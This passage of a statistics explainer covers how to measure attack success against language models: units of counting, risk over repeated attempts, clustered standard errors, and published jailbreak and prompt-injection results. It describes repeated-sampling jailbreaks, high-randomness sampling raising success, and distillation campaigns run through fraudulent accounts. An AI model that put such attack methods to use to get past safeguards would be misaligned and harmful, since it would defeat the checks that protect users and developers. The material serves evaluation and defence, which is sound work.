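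Challenges affect the pooled rate in the same way. The success rate per attempt ranged from 28.14% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, which had 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total. Leaving out the hardest challenge would raise the pooled rate by a third, to about 2.6%. The rate per user-challenge pair would rise only slightly, from 48.8% to 51.0%, because just 311 of the 6,627 pairs involved that challenge.

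The paper's main finding also depends on the unit. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of pairs that involved any automation and in 47.6% of entirely manual pairs. The comparison could look different per attempt. Mulla and colleagues describe an automated session that succeeded on its 614th attempt and a manual session, on another challenge, that succeeded on its 12th. Each counts as one successful session, but their success rates per attempt are 0.16% and 8.3%.

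The number of requests was the strongest signal in the classifier that helped label sessions as automated. Pairs were therefore labelled "automated" partly because they had many attempts, and the number of attempts may explain some of their advantage. Users also chose when to automate, and Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that users had more reason to do so on harder challenges.

Even the paper's figure for how common automation was changes units, from 5.2% of users in the abstract to 5.2% of attacks in the introduction. The underlying count is 347 of the 6,627 user-challenge pairs. By session, the share is 4.38%. The share by attempt can't be calculated, because multiplying the paper's average of 472.5 attempts per automated session by its 868 automated sessions gives nearly twice the number of attempts in the whole dataset.

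### The definition of a session changes the rate per session

Users and attempts have natural boundaries, but analysts have to decide where one session ends and the next begins. In the Crucible analysis, a session is a series of attempts by one user on one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. Mulla and colleagues also removed sessions shorter than one second as probable technical artefacts, leaving 19,823 sessions.

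To see how much the cut-off matters, suppose a user makes attempts at 0, 3, 12, 14 and 40 minutes, and only the last succeeds.

| Longest gap allowed within a session | Sessions | Share of sessions with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 20% |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 33% |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 100% |

Excluding sessions shorter than five minutes could also change the rate. If a session's length is measured from its first attempt to its last, a session with one attempt has a length of zero and would be excluded. That would remove the user's only success, leaving a rate of 0 out of 2.

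The same thing happens across a whole dataset. If the cut-off is so short that every attempt is its own session, Crucible's per-session rate equals its per-attempt rate, 1.97%. With no cut-off, each user-challenge pair is one session and the rate is 48.79%. Under the five-minute rule, the rate is between 16% and 21% (3,233 to 4,214 of 19,823 sessions), assuming the removed sessions included no successes. A longer cut-off would usually raise the rate, because it joins failed sessions to each other or to successful ones, but it lowers the rate when it joins two successful sessions.

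A five-minute cut-off is probably too short to capture a whole effort. The median time from a user's first attempt on a challenge to their success was 22 minutes, including breaks. Someone who pauses for ten minutes to think and then succeeds is counted as having one failed session and one successful one, although they may have learned what they needed in the failed session. A tester who reports a rate per session can check how much it depends on the cut-off by recomputing it with several others.

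### Some published counts cannot be converted

A reader who needs a different unit can recalculate the rate only if the publisher has published enough detail. In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, for example, Anthropic flagged 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each, but did not report the total number of harmful responses. Those four prompts could account for anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.22%. The count of flagged prompts also depends on how many responses were sampled, since a sixth might have been harmful for a prompt that had looked safe.

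Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments to compare published attack methods on equal terms, because reanalysing existing logs wasn't enough. A file with one row per response, listing the prompt, session, user and any known campaign, would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

### User rates and message rates in deployment

Companies that run chatbots face the same choice when they report how common a problem is among the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both kinds of rate for three sensitive situations.

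| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user rates are three to seven times as high as the message rates. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* reports 800 million weekly users, so a user rate of 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. That number matters for planning crisis support. The message rate is more useful for estimating how much text a detection system has to handle.

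The ratio of the two rates also tells us something about the users. If the same definition applies to both, then

message rate / user rate = (flagged messages per affected user) / (messages per average user).

For psychosis and mania, the ratio is one seventh, so if the average user exchanged 70 messages a week, an affected user would have about ten flagged messages. The estimate is rough because OpenAI rounded the message rate to 0.01%, and the unrounded figures could give a ratio between about one fifteenth and one quarter.

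The figures on suicide can't be compared in this way, because their definitions differ. The user rate covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message rate also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The user rate would presumably be higher than 0.15% under the broader definition.

Detection errors can distort user rates much more than message rates. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, each user exchanges 100 messages a week, and one flagged message is enough to count the user. Errors alone would then flag only 0.001% of messages but 0.1% of users, more than the reported rate for psychosis and mania. The user rate also depends on the period, since more people will have at least one flagged message in a month than in a week.

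OpenAI also reports that a model update reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the situation. This rate is per response, and the number of people who receive at least one such response could have fallen by less, because someone who has many sensitive exchanges may still receive one.

These appear to be the most recent figures from OpenAI that give both rates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) has no new figures, but it describes risks that become visible only across separate conversations, when a request that looks harmless follows worrying signs in an earlier chat. To catch them, OpenAI now has a model write short notes about earlier conversations in rare, high-risk cases. Scoring each message or conversation separately would miss these risks, even if the analyst later added up the results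 by user.

### One attacker can control thousands of accounts

A service can usually identify its users only by account, and one person or organisation can hold many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to distil its Claude models, which means training other models on their outputs. It attributes the campaigns to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and reports that the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of Anthropic's terms.

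That is an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account and more than five million per campaign. An analyst who treated each account as an independent attacker would count 24,000 attackers instead of three. The accounts in a campaign were closely tied together. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

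Success per account is also a poor measure of a defence against such a campaign. The services that sold this access replaced banned accounts with new ones, so a developer could ban most of the accounts while the campaign's operators still collected all the data they wanted.

The opposite mismatch occurs when several people use one account. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes attackers who stole a customer's API key (a credential that lets software use the model) and ran attacks with it for about three weeks. Grouping results by key would have combined the attackers' requests with any the customer made.

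Published statistics sometimes count accounts as attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and called them 832 actors. They report that the share of actors with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second.

Any operator with several accounts is counted several times. Suppose the second half of the year had 400 accounts, of which 224 scored medium or higher, and one operator held 100 of the 224. Counting that operator once would reduce the share from 56% to 42%. Nothing in the paper suggests an overlap that large, but the size of the increase depends on how many operators there were.

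Counting by campaign leaves far fewer results, though each one can be more informative. Kaur compares two hypothetical tests. In one, a skilled campaign would succeed against an unsafe system 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If that campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine. In the other, testers run a fixed list of prompts that would draw harmful responses 0.1% of the time from the unsafe system and 0.05% of the time from the safe one. They would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to raise the odds by the same factor.

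### Linking errors can push the rate either way

Counting campaigns requires working out which accounts belong together. Anthropic linked accounts using IP addresses, technical details of the requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In some cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors.

Each of these signals can mislead. For example, people change IP addresses. Crucible had more IP addresses than users in all ten countries for which Mulla and colleagues give figures, with 1,201 addresses for 559 users in the United States. Treating each address as a person would count many users as several people.

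Linking accounts because they share infrastructure can merge unrelated customers into a campaign. One proxy network in Anthropic's report ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. By contrast, Moonshot used several types of account, which made its activity harder to recognise as a single operation.

Even when investigators know a lot about the accounts, where one campaign ends and another begins can be a matter of judgement. Anthropic found several criminal groups, all suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters hacking collective, each with its own tools and ways of working. It concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of one operation. Treating them as one makes sense for an investigator trying to disrupt the operation, but a statistician estimating how often such attackers succeed might count the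 groups separately if they chose their targets and developed their methods independently.

The consequences can be large. Suppose there are 20 campaigns with five accounts each, and four of the campaigns succeed, each through one account.

| How the analyst links the accounts | Units | Successful units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Not at all, so each account is a unit | 100 | 4 | 4% |
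| Unrelated campaigns wrongly merged in pairs, with no two successes in the same pair | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Correctly for successful campaigns, not at all for the others | 84 | 4 | 5% |

Splitting one campaign into several by mistake makes attackers look less successful than they are. It also makes the error bar too narrow, because the analyst treats related accounts as independent. Merging separate campaigns by mistake makes attackers look more successful than they are and usually makes the error bar too wide. The rate per attempt is the same in every row, but its error bar still depends on how accounts are linked into campaigns.

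The last row may be the most realistic for a live service, because investigators have more reason to trace the accounts behind a successful attack. A failed campaign may remain in the data as five unconnected accounts. Some failed campaigns will go unnoticed and be missing from the total, which pushes the rate back up.

The organisers of a red-teaming contest can prevent many of these errors by asking participants to declare their teammates and any attacks they borrowed. A company studying real attackers can't do that, but it can calculate the rate twice, once linking accounts only on strong evidence such as a shared payment method, and once linking them on any shared infrastructure. If the two rates were 4% and 40%, the company would know too little about who its attackers are to rely on a rate per campaign.

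## How does risk grow when an attacker can try again?

Most attackers can try again after a failure, so a developer often needs to know the chance of at least one success in k attempts. That chance can be much higher than the success rate per attempt. On Crucible, about 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved the challenge in nearly half of the user-challenge pairs.

In the simplest case, every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, which gives

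success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299.

### The average success rate is not enough

Testers usually try many scenarios, and some are easier to break than others. Putting the average success rate across scenarios into the formula can therefore give a badly wrong answer. In each column of the table, the average success rate per attempt is 1%.

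| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario at 1% | Success rates spread between scenarios | 2% of scenarios at 50%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% | 2.0% |

In the last column, ten attempts will almost certainly break the vulnerable scenarios, and no number of attempts will break the others. Testers who averaged the success rates across scenarios before calculating the risk over 100 attempts would report 63%, when the true figure is 2%.

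The correct order is to calculate the chance of success within k attempts for each scenario and then average the results. Averaging the success rates per attempt first can only overstate the risk, because raising a scenario's rate from 0% to 1% adds far more to the chance of success within 100 attempts than raising it from 50% to 51%. When the rate per attempt averages 1% across scenarios, the average chance of success within 100 attempts can be anywhere from 1% (if attacks always work in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest) to 63% (if the rate is 1% in every scenario).

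Averaging first is right only when the attacker picks a new harmful request at random for every attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this case in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Each attempt succeeds with the average probability, so even in the last column the attacker has a 63% chance within 100 attempts. An attacker who needs one specific outcome has a 2% chance against the same system. A developer who publishes a rate for repeated attempts needs to say whether the attacker may switch targets.

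### A formula for scenarios that differ

The middle column of the table assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives an exact formula:

success within k attempts = 1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1) / (α + β + k − 1)].

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. The factors get closer to 1 as attempts continue, because the scenarios still unbroken are increasingly the hard ones. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, as in the middle column, the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, but after 100 failures the next attempt has a 0.09% chance, although neither the attacker nor the system has changed.

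Feng and colleagues show that when the number of attempts k is large, the share of unbroken scenarios shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α). Making ten times as many attempts cuts that share by about a fifth if α is 0.1, and by nine tenths if α is 1. A small α means many scenarios have attack success probabilities very close to zero.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running thousands of attempts on every scenario is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict the results from a smaller test. It starts with n attempts on each harmful request and finds the α and β that best explain the numbers of successes. The main version then predicts success within a larger number of attempts, N:

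predicted success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − observed success within n attempts) × (n / N)^α.

For example, suppose 60% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts and α is 0.4. For 1,000 attempts, SABER multiplies the remaining 40% by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, which leaves about 16% that never succeed. It therefore predicts that about 84% of requests succeed at least once.

The researchers tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Across the 12 combinations, SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict results for 1,000 attempts. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method. Its largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

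The baseline applies 1 − (1 − p)^N to each request separately, before any averaging, using that request's observed success rate. It therefore treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible to break. But a request with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. SABER avoids this error by using the results from all requests to estimate how many have low but nonzero success rates.

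The same experiments show that the better of two attack methods can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had the lower success rate on a single attempt but overtook the other by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

The variance of SABER's estimate of α is inversely proportional to the number of requests, much as an ordinary error bar narrows with more users. With 80 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it rose to 2.9.

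### When extrapolation fails

SABER assumes that repeated attempts on the same request are independent and have a fixed chance of success. This is reasonable for software that generates each attempt afresh, but people learn from their failures. A more general formula allows for this:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ),

where hⱼ is the chance that attempt j succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance on each of the first 50 attempts, then finds a better approach and has a 10% chance on each of the next 50. The chance of success within 100 attempts is 99.7%, but someone who extrapolated from the first 50 would predict 63%. The opposite error is possible too, if the developer bans the attacker or fixes the weakness partway through.

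Learning can also be hard to see in the data. It raises h as attempts continue, but h also falls as the easier scenarios are broken and drop out. If the two effects cancel, the results look as if every scenario were equally hard and the attacker had learned nothing. Testers could check for learning by giving the unbroken scenarios to a new attacker of similar ability. If the new attacker starts with a lower success rate than the first had reached, the first attacker had probably learned something.

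A beta distribution can't represent scenarios that are impossible to break. It implies that every scenario eventually breaks, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fixed share of requests has a success probability of exactly zero. That share is hard to estimate because a short test can't distinguish zero from a very small probability.

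The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 performed on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The table compares these rates with predictions from four different assumptions, all of which treat attempts on each scenario as independent.

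| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | – |
| Every scenario has a 4.7% chance | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Beta distribution matched to the first two results | 4.7% | 33.6% | 85% | 99% |
| 63% of scenarios have a 7.5% chance, the rest zero | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
| 61% of scenarios have a 7.7% chance, the rest 0.05% | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 76% |

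The first two assumptions predict far too many successes at 100 attempts. The last two match the reported results about equally well, but their predictions for 1,000 attempts differ by 13 points. If each attempt at a scenario has a 0.05% chance of success, all 100 attempts will fail about 95% of the time, so we can't tell from the published figures which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth. SABER itself might predict better than the beta distribution in the table because it would use the number of successes in each scenario instead of overall averages.

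Like any attack success rate, the prediction also depends on the attack method, the model, the judge and the requests in the test.

### Comparisons need equal numbers of attempts

The success rates of two attack methods are hard to compare if the methods had different numbers of attempts. For example, a newer method had 392 tries per goal, while an older one had a single try. A larger sample would make both rates more precise, but it wouldn't make the comparison fairer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another. They suggest giving the older method 392 tries as well, drawn from the 500 candidate attacks it generates for each goal.

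The newer method varied the settings that control how random a model's responses are, and its developers concluded that some settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings, but the rate of success within 49 responses rose steadily with randomness. As in the table of 1% averages, the risk over many tries depended on how the chance of success was spread across requests. With more randomness, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

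Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating the same request. An earlier study had given 17 attack methods about 50 tries each but compared them with unmodified requests that had only one try. On one of the safest models in that study, the best attack succeeded on 88% of requests, and most of the others succeeded on less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests to the same model 50 times each, with its sampling set to be very random, and succeeded on 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. But the result suggests that much of these attacks' apparent success may come from the number of tries.

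A more recent study, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems when testing eight attack methods on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. On one model, a method that generated up to 25 responses per request succeeded on 64% of requests, while one that generated a single response succeeded on 32%. When both could generate at most five responses, the first method's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut the first method from five separate searches to one. They ran the experiment only once and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

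Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack. With one response per request, all three of their automatic judges found no successes. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests with at least one success depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Requests with a success in 100 responses |
|---|---|
| Keyword check, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase | 100% |
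| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| AI judge following written criteria | 50% |
| Informal review by a researcher | about 42% |

The keyword check counted some incoherent text as success, and any judge has more chances to produce a false positive as responses accumulate. Even so, the two stricter assessments suggest that the model would eventually have complied with many requests it had refused once. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful responses less likely without ruling them out.

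A test with one response per request could easily miss this. If each response had a 0.7% chance of success, about half of the requests would succeed within 100 responses, but a test with one response to each of the 50 requests would find no successes about 70% of the time.

Two attacks limited to the same number of responses can still use different amounts of resources, because some methods use other AI models or heavy computation to prepare each attempt. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, along with the other resources used, and giving unmodified requests the same number of tries as the attacks.

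### What published figures for repeated attempts count

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives early figures for AI agents from a competition held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper reports an overall success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions rather than attempts. Participants got every model to show every targeted behaviour at least once, so the rate per behaviour was 100%.

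The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the 44 behaviours. With ten queries the share was close to 100% for most models, and by 100 queries nearly all the models had failed on nearly all the behaviours. These figures apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, and someone starting from nothing would probably need more attempts. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones have done much better on some tests.

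Anthropic now includes results for repeated attempts in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. VentureBeat describes the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With the extra safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

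The first of these figures is a rate per attempt. The 200-attempt figures must be rates per item that can be attacked 200 times, such as a scenario, so the two kinds of figure have different denominators. Combining the two environments would also repeat the averaging mistake. Their average success rate on a single attempt is 8.9%, and the simple formula therefore predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts, but the two actual results without safeguards average 39%.

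Later cards count attacks differently and allow different numbers of attempts. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% when safeguards were added. The same card covers tests by professional red-teamers in 129 web environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

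In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the system card for their successors, which also has a section on prompt injection.

A success rate over 15 attempts limits what the rate for a single attempt could be, but doesn't determine it exactly. If attempts on each scenario are independent, Opus 5's 2.0% over 15 attempts implies an average success rate per attempt of between 0.13% and 2.0%. The lower limit applies if all scenarios are equally hard, and the upper limit applies if attacks always work in 2% of scenarios and never in the others.

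An attacker's chance of succeeding within k attempts can't fall as k rises, so the success rate for a larger number of attempts is an upper limit on the rate for a smaller number. If attacks on Opus 5 have a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts, their rate within ten is 2.0% or less. The rate for Opus 4.5 within ten attempts was 33.6%, so the difference in the number of attempts can't explain the improvement, although different attacks or scenarios could.

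## How are standard errors and intervals computed for clustered results?

The design effect formula needs a value for ρ and clusters of equal size. The cluster-robust standard error needs neither, because it is calculated from the differences between each cluster's total and the total expected at the overall rate. It allows any pattern of dependence within a cluster, provided that the clusters are independent of each other, there are many of them, and none dominates the data.

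### The cluster-robust standard error, term by term

Suppose six users make a total of 100 attempts in sessions of ten, and 20 succeed. A user's surplus is how many successes they had minus how many would be expected at the overall success rate of 20%.

| User | Successes in each session | Attempts | Successes | Expected | Surplus | Surplus squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 | +4 | 16 |
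| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 1, 0 | 20 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| D | 2, 1 | 20 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 0, 2 | 20 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| F | 5, 3 | 20 | 8 | 4 | +4 | 16 |
| Total | | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 50 |

Miller writes the squared standard error as the sum of two terms:

SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, s̄ is the overall rate, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different results from the same cluster. The first term is 0.2 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.0016.

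The second term measures how much results from the same user vary together. Each of user A's six successes is 0.8 above the overall rate, and each of the four failures is 0.2 below it. The product of these deviations is 0.64 for two successes, 0.04 for two failures, and −0.16 for a success and a failure. The products for user A's 90 ordered pairs add up to 12. User D, whose success rate is close to average, contributes −1.6. The total for all six users is 34, so the second term is 34 / 10,000 = 0.0034.

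The terms add up to a variance of 0.005, which gives a standard error of 7.1 percentage points instead of the ordinary 4.0. The 95% interval widens from 12.2%–27.8% to 6.1%–33.9%.

There is a shortcut that avoids listing pairs. Squaring a user's surplus produces that user's own squared deviations and all of the pair products at once, so

SE = √(sum of squared surpluses) / n = √50 / 100 = 7.1 points.

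### Choosing the level of clustering

Grouping the example by session instead of by user gives surpluses of +4, −2, −1, −2, 0, −1, −2, 0, +3 and +1. Their squares sum to 40, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points. Grouping by user also adds the products of surpluses from different sessions of the same user, which contribute 4 for user C, who did badly twice, and 6 for user F, who did well twice.

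The choice of clusters can decide the conclusion. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, used about 1.5 million records to estimate how the minimum wage affects teenage employment in the United States. The estimate was 5.3 standard errors from zero without clustering, 2.6 with clustering by state and year together, 1.4 by state and 1.0 by region.

Clustering too finely, for example by session when the same users return, makes tests reject true hypotheses too often, and increasingly so as attempts accumulate from the same number of users. Clustering too coarsely usually does less harm, but it widens intervals unnecessarily and leaves fewer clusters from which to estimate the standard error. Two common rules of thumb are to use the coarsest feasible level and to use whichever level gives the largest standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues consider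 the second safer when there are few coarse clusters, because standard errors based on few clusters tend to be too small. If testers assign a safeguard to some users and not others, they should cluster by user or more coarsely.

Analysts can also test whether a finer level of clustering is adequate. *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) compares the variance estimates from two levels, one nested inside the other. In the example, the test would check whether the difference of 10 between the user and session totals is larger than chance would produce. With only six users, it would have little power to detect a real difference. Choosing the level by such a test also makes the final analysis overconfident, because the test sometimes misses real dependence. Knowing that the same people ran several sessions is a better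 reason to cluster by user than any test result.

### When users and scenarios both create dependence

Users and scenarios usually cross, so neither grouping captures all of the dependence. Suppose each session in the example involved one of five scenarios.

| Scenario | Users and their successes in ten attempts | Successes out of 20 | Surplus | Surplus squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 6, F 3 | 9 | +5 | 25 |
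| 2 | B 0, C 1 | 1 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | D 1, F 5 | 6 | +2 | 4 |
| 4 | C 0, E 0 | 0 | −4 | 16 |
| 5 | D 2, E 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Two-way clustering adds the sums for users and for scenarios, then subtracts the sum for each combination of user and scenario:

SE² = (user sum + scenario sum − combination sum) / n² = (50 + 54 − 40) / 10,000 = 0.0064.

The subtraction is necessary because two results that share both a user and a scenario are counted in each of the first two sums. The standard error is now 8.0 points. Clustering only by the combination would give 6.3 points, because it treats one user's attempts at different scenarios as unrelated.

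The subtraction occasionally produces a negative variance. Omitting the subtraction avoids this and is valid under some assumptions, but raises the standard error here to 10.2 points. MacKinnon and colleagues add that the theory is less settled for two-way clustering than for clustering by one grouping.

Five scenarios also provide very little information about scenarios in general. If the claim covers only these five, the tester can cluster by user alone.

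### Comparing two models tested by the same users

When the same users attack two models, the difference between each user's results on the two models is the most informative quantity. Suppose the six users make matching attempts against a second model and succeed 4, 0, 0, 2, 1 and 5 times. The second model's success rate is 12%, 8 percentage points lower than the first's.

Miller's paired, clustered formula applies the same calculation to the differences between two models. Subtracting the second model's successes from the first's for each user gives 2, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3. The average difference is 0.08 per attempt, so the expected difference is 0.8 for a user with ten attempts and 1.6 for a user with 20. The squared deviations from these expected values add up to 5.12, so the standard error is √5.12 / 100, or 2.3 percentage points.

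| How the analyst treats the data | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the 8-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 5.2 points | −2.1 to 18.1 |
| Clustered by user, models treated as separate samples | 8.6 points | −8.9 to 24.9 |
| Clustered by user, using differences within users | 2.3 points | 3.6 to 12.4 |

Users A and F are the strongest attackers against both models, so most of the variation between users cancels when the models are compared. Accounting properly for clustering can therefore give a comparison a smaller standard error than the naive calculation does.

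The pairing doesn't remove the effects of practice. If everyone attacks the same model first, any skill they gain raises their success rate against the second model. Testers can deal with this by randomising the order for each user.

The calculation also assumes that every user attacks both models. If the developer gives a new safeguard to one user and compares that user with everyone else, the ordinary clustered standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. A single treated user provides no information about how much treated users vary. MacKinnon and colleagues find that the problem often shrinks quickly as the number of treated clusters grows, but that adding untreated clusters doesn't help.

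### Too few users

With six users, the standard error is calculated from only six squared surpluses, so it is imprecise. It also tends to be too small, because the overall rate is calculated from the same users and is therefore closer to their results than the true rate is.

The most common correction multiplies the squared standard error by G / (G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and replaces 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. For six users, the standard error rises from 7.1 to 7.7 points and the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.57, so the interval for the first model becomes 0.1% to 39.9%. For the 40 users in the running example, the correction widens the interval only slightly, from 1.7%–8.3% to 1.6%–8.4%. The corrected interval for the 8-point difference between the two models is 1.6 to 14.4 points, which still excludes zero.

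MacKinnon and colleagues describe two further versions, known as CV₂ and CV₃, that adjust each cluster's surplus for its influence on the overall estimate. CV₃ is the easier to explain. The analyst leaves out one cluster at a time, recalculates the rate, and computes

SE² = [(G − 1) / G] × Σ (rate without cluster g − overall rate)².

In the example, the rate ranges from 15.0% without user F to 23.8% without user C, and the standard error is again 7.7 points. The versions differ more when clusters are unequal. Simulations suggest that CV₃ usually gives the most reliable tests, though it can be too cautious.

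No fixed number of clusters is enough in every case. The common correction works fairly well with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, but it can fail with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. MacKinnon and colleagues reject the thresholds of 42 or 50 clusters that some economists have used.

Clustered standard errors are less reliable when success rates are low, as they often are in safety testing. If most users never succeed and a few succeed often, some samples will contain no skilled users by chance. Those samples produce both a low rate and a small standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true rate. If nobody in the sample succeeds, every surplus is zero and the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

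A tester who sees no successes can count users instead of attempts. If none of 40 independent users succeeds in 25 attempts each, the 95% Wilson interval (a formula for proportions that behaves well near zero) gives an upper limit of 8.8% for the share of users who would succeed at least once in 25 attempts. The average success rate per attempt can't be higher than that share, so the same limit applies to it, however strongly each user's attempts are correlated.

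### Simulations with small clustered datasets

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested Miller's method on simulated data. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors.) They drew a true overall success rate, gave each cluster its own rate around it, and generated successes and failures. They used 100 true rates with 200 datasets at each sample size, from 3 to 100 results, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

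In small datasets, neither the ordinary interval nor the clustered one contained the true rate as often as it should. Among the methods compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster came close to the intended frequency at every sample size. It starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values before the data are considered, and updates it using each cluster's number of successes.

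The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model, because the researchers analysed the data with the same kind of model that generated them. They checked this by changing how they drew the overall rate, and the Bayesian intervals still performed well. They also fixed the rate at 95%, which by symmetry resembles a safety test with a 5% success rate. But in all of these checks, the cluster rates followed a beta distribution and the amount of clustering came from the distribution the model assumed, and real users might not fit either distribution.

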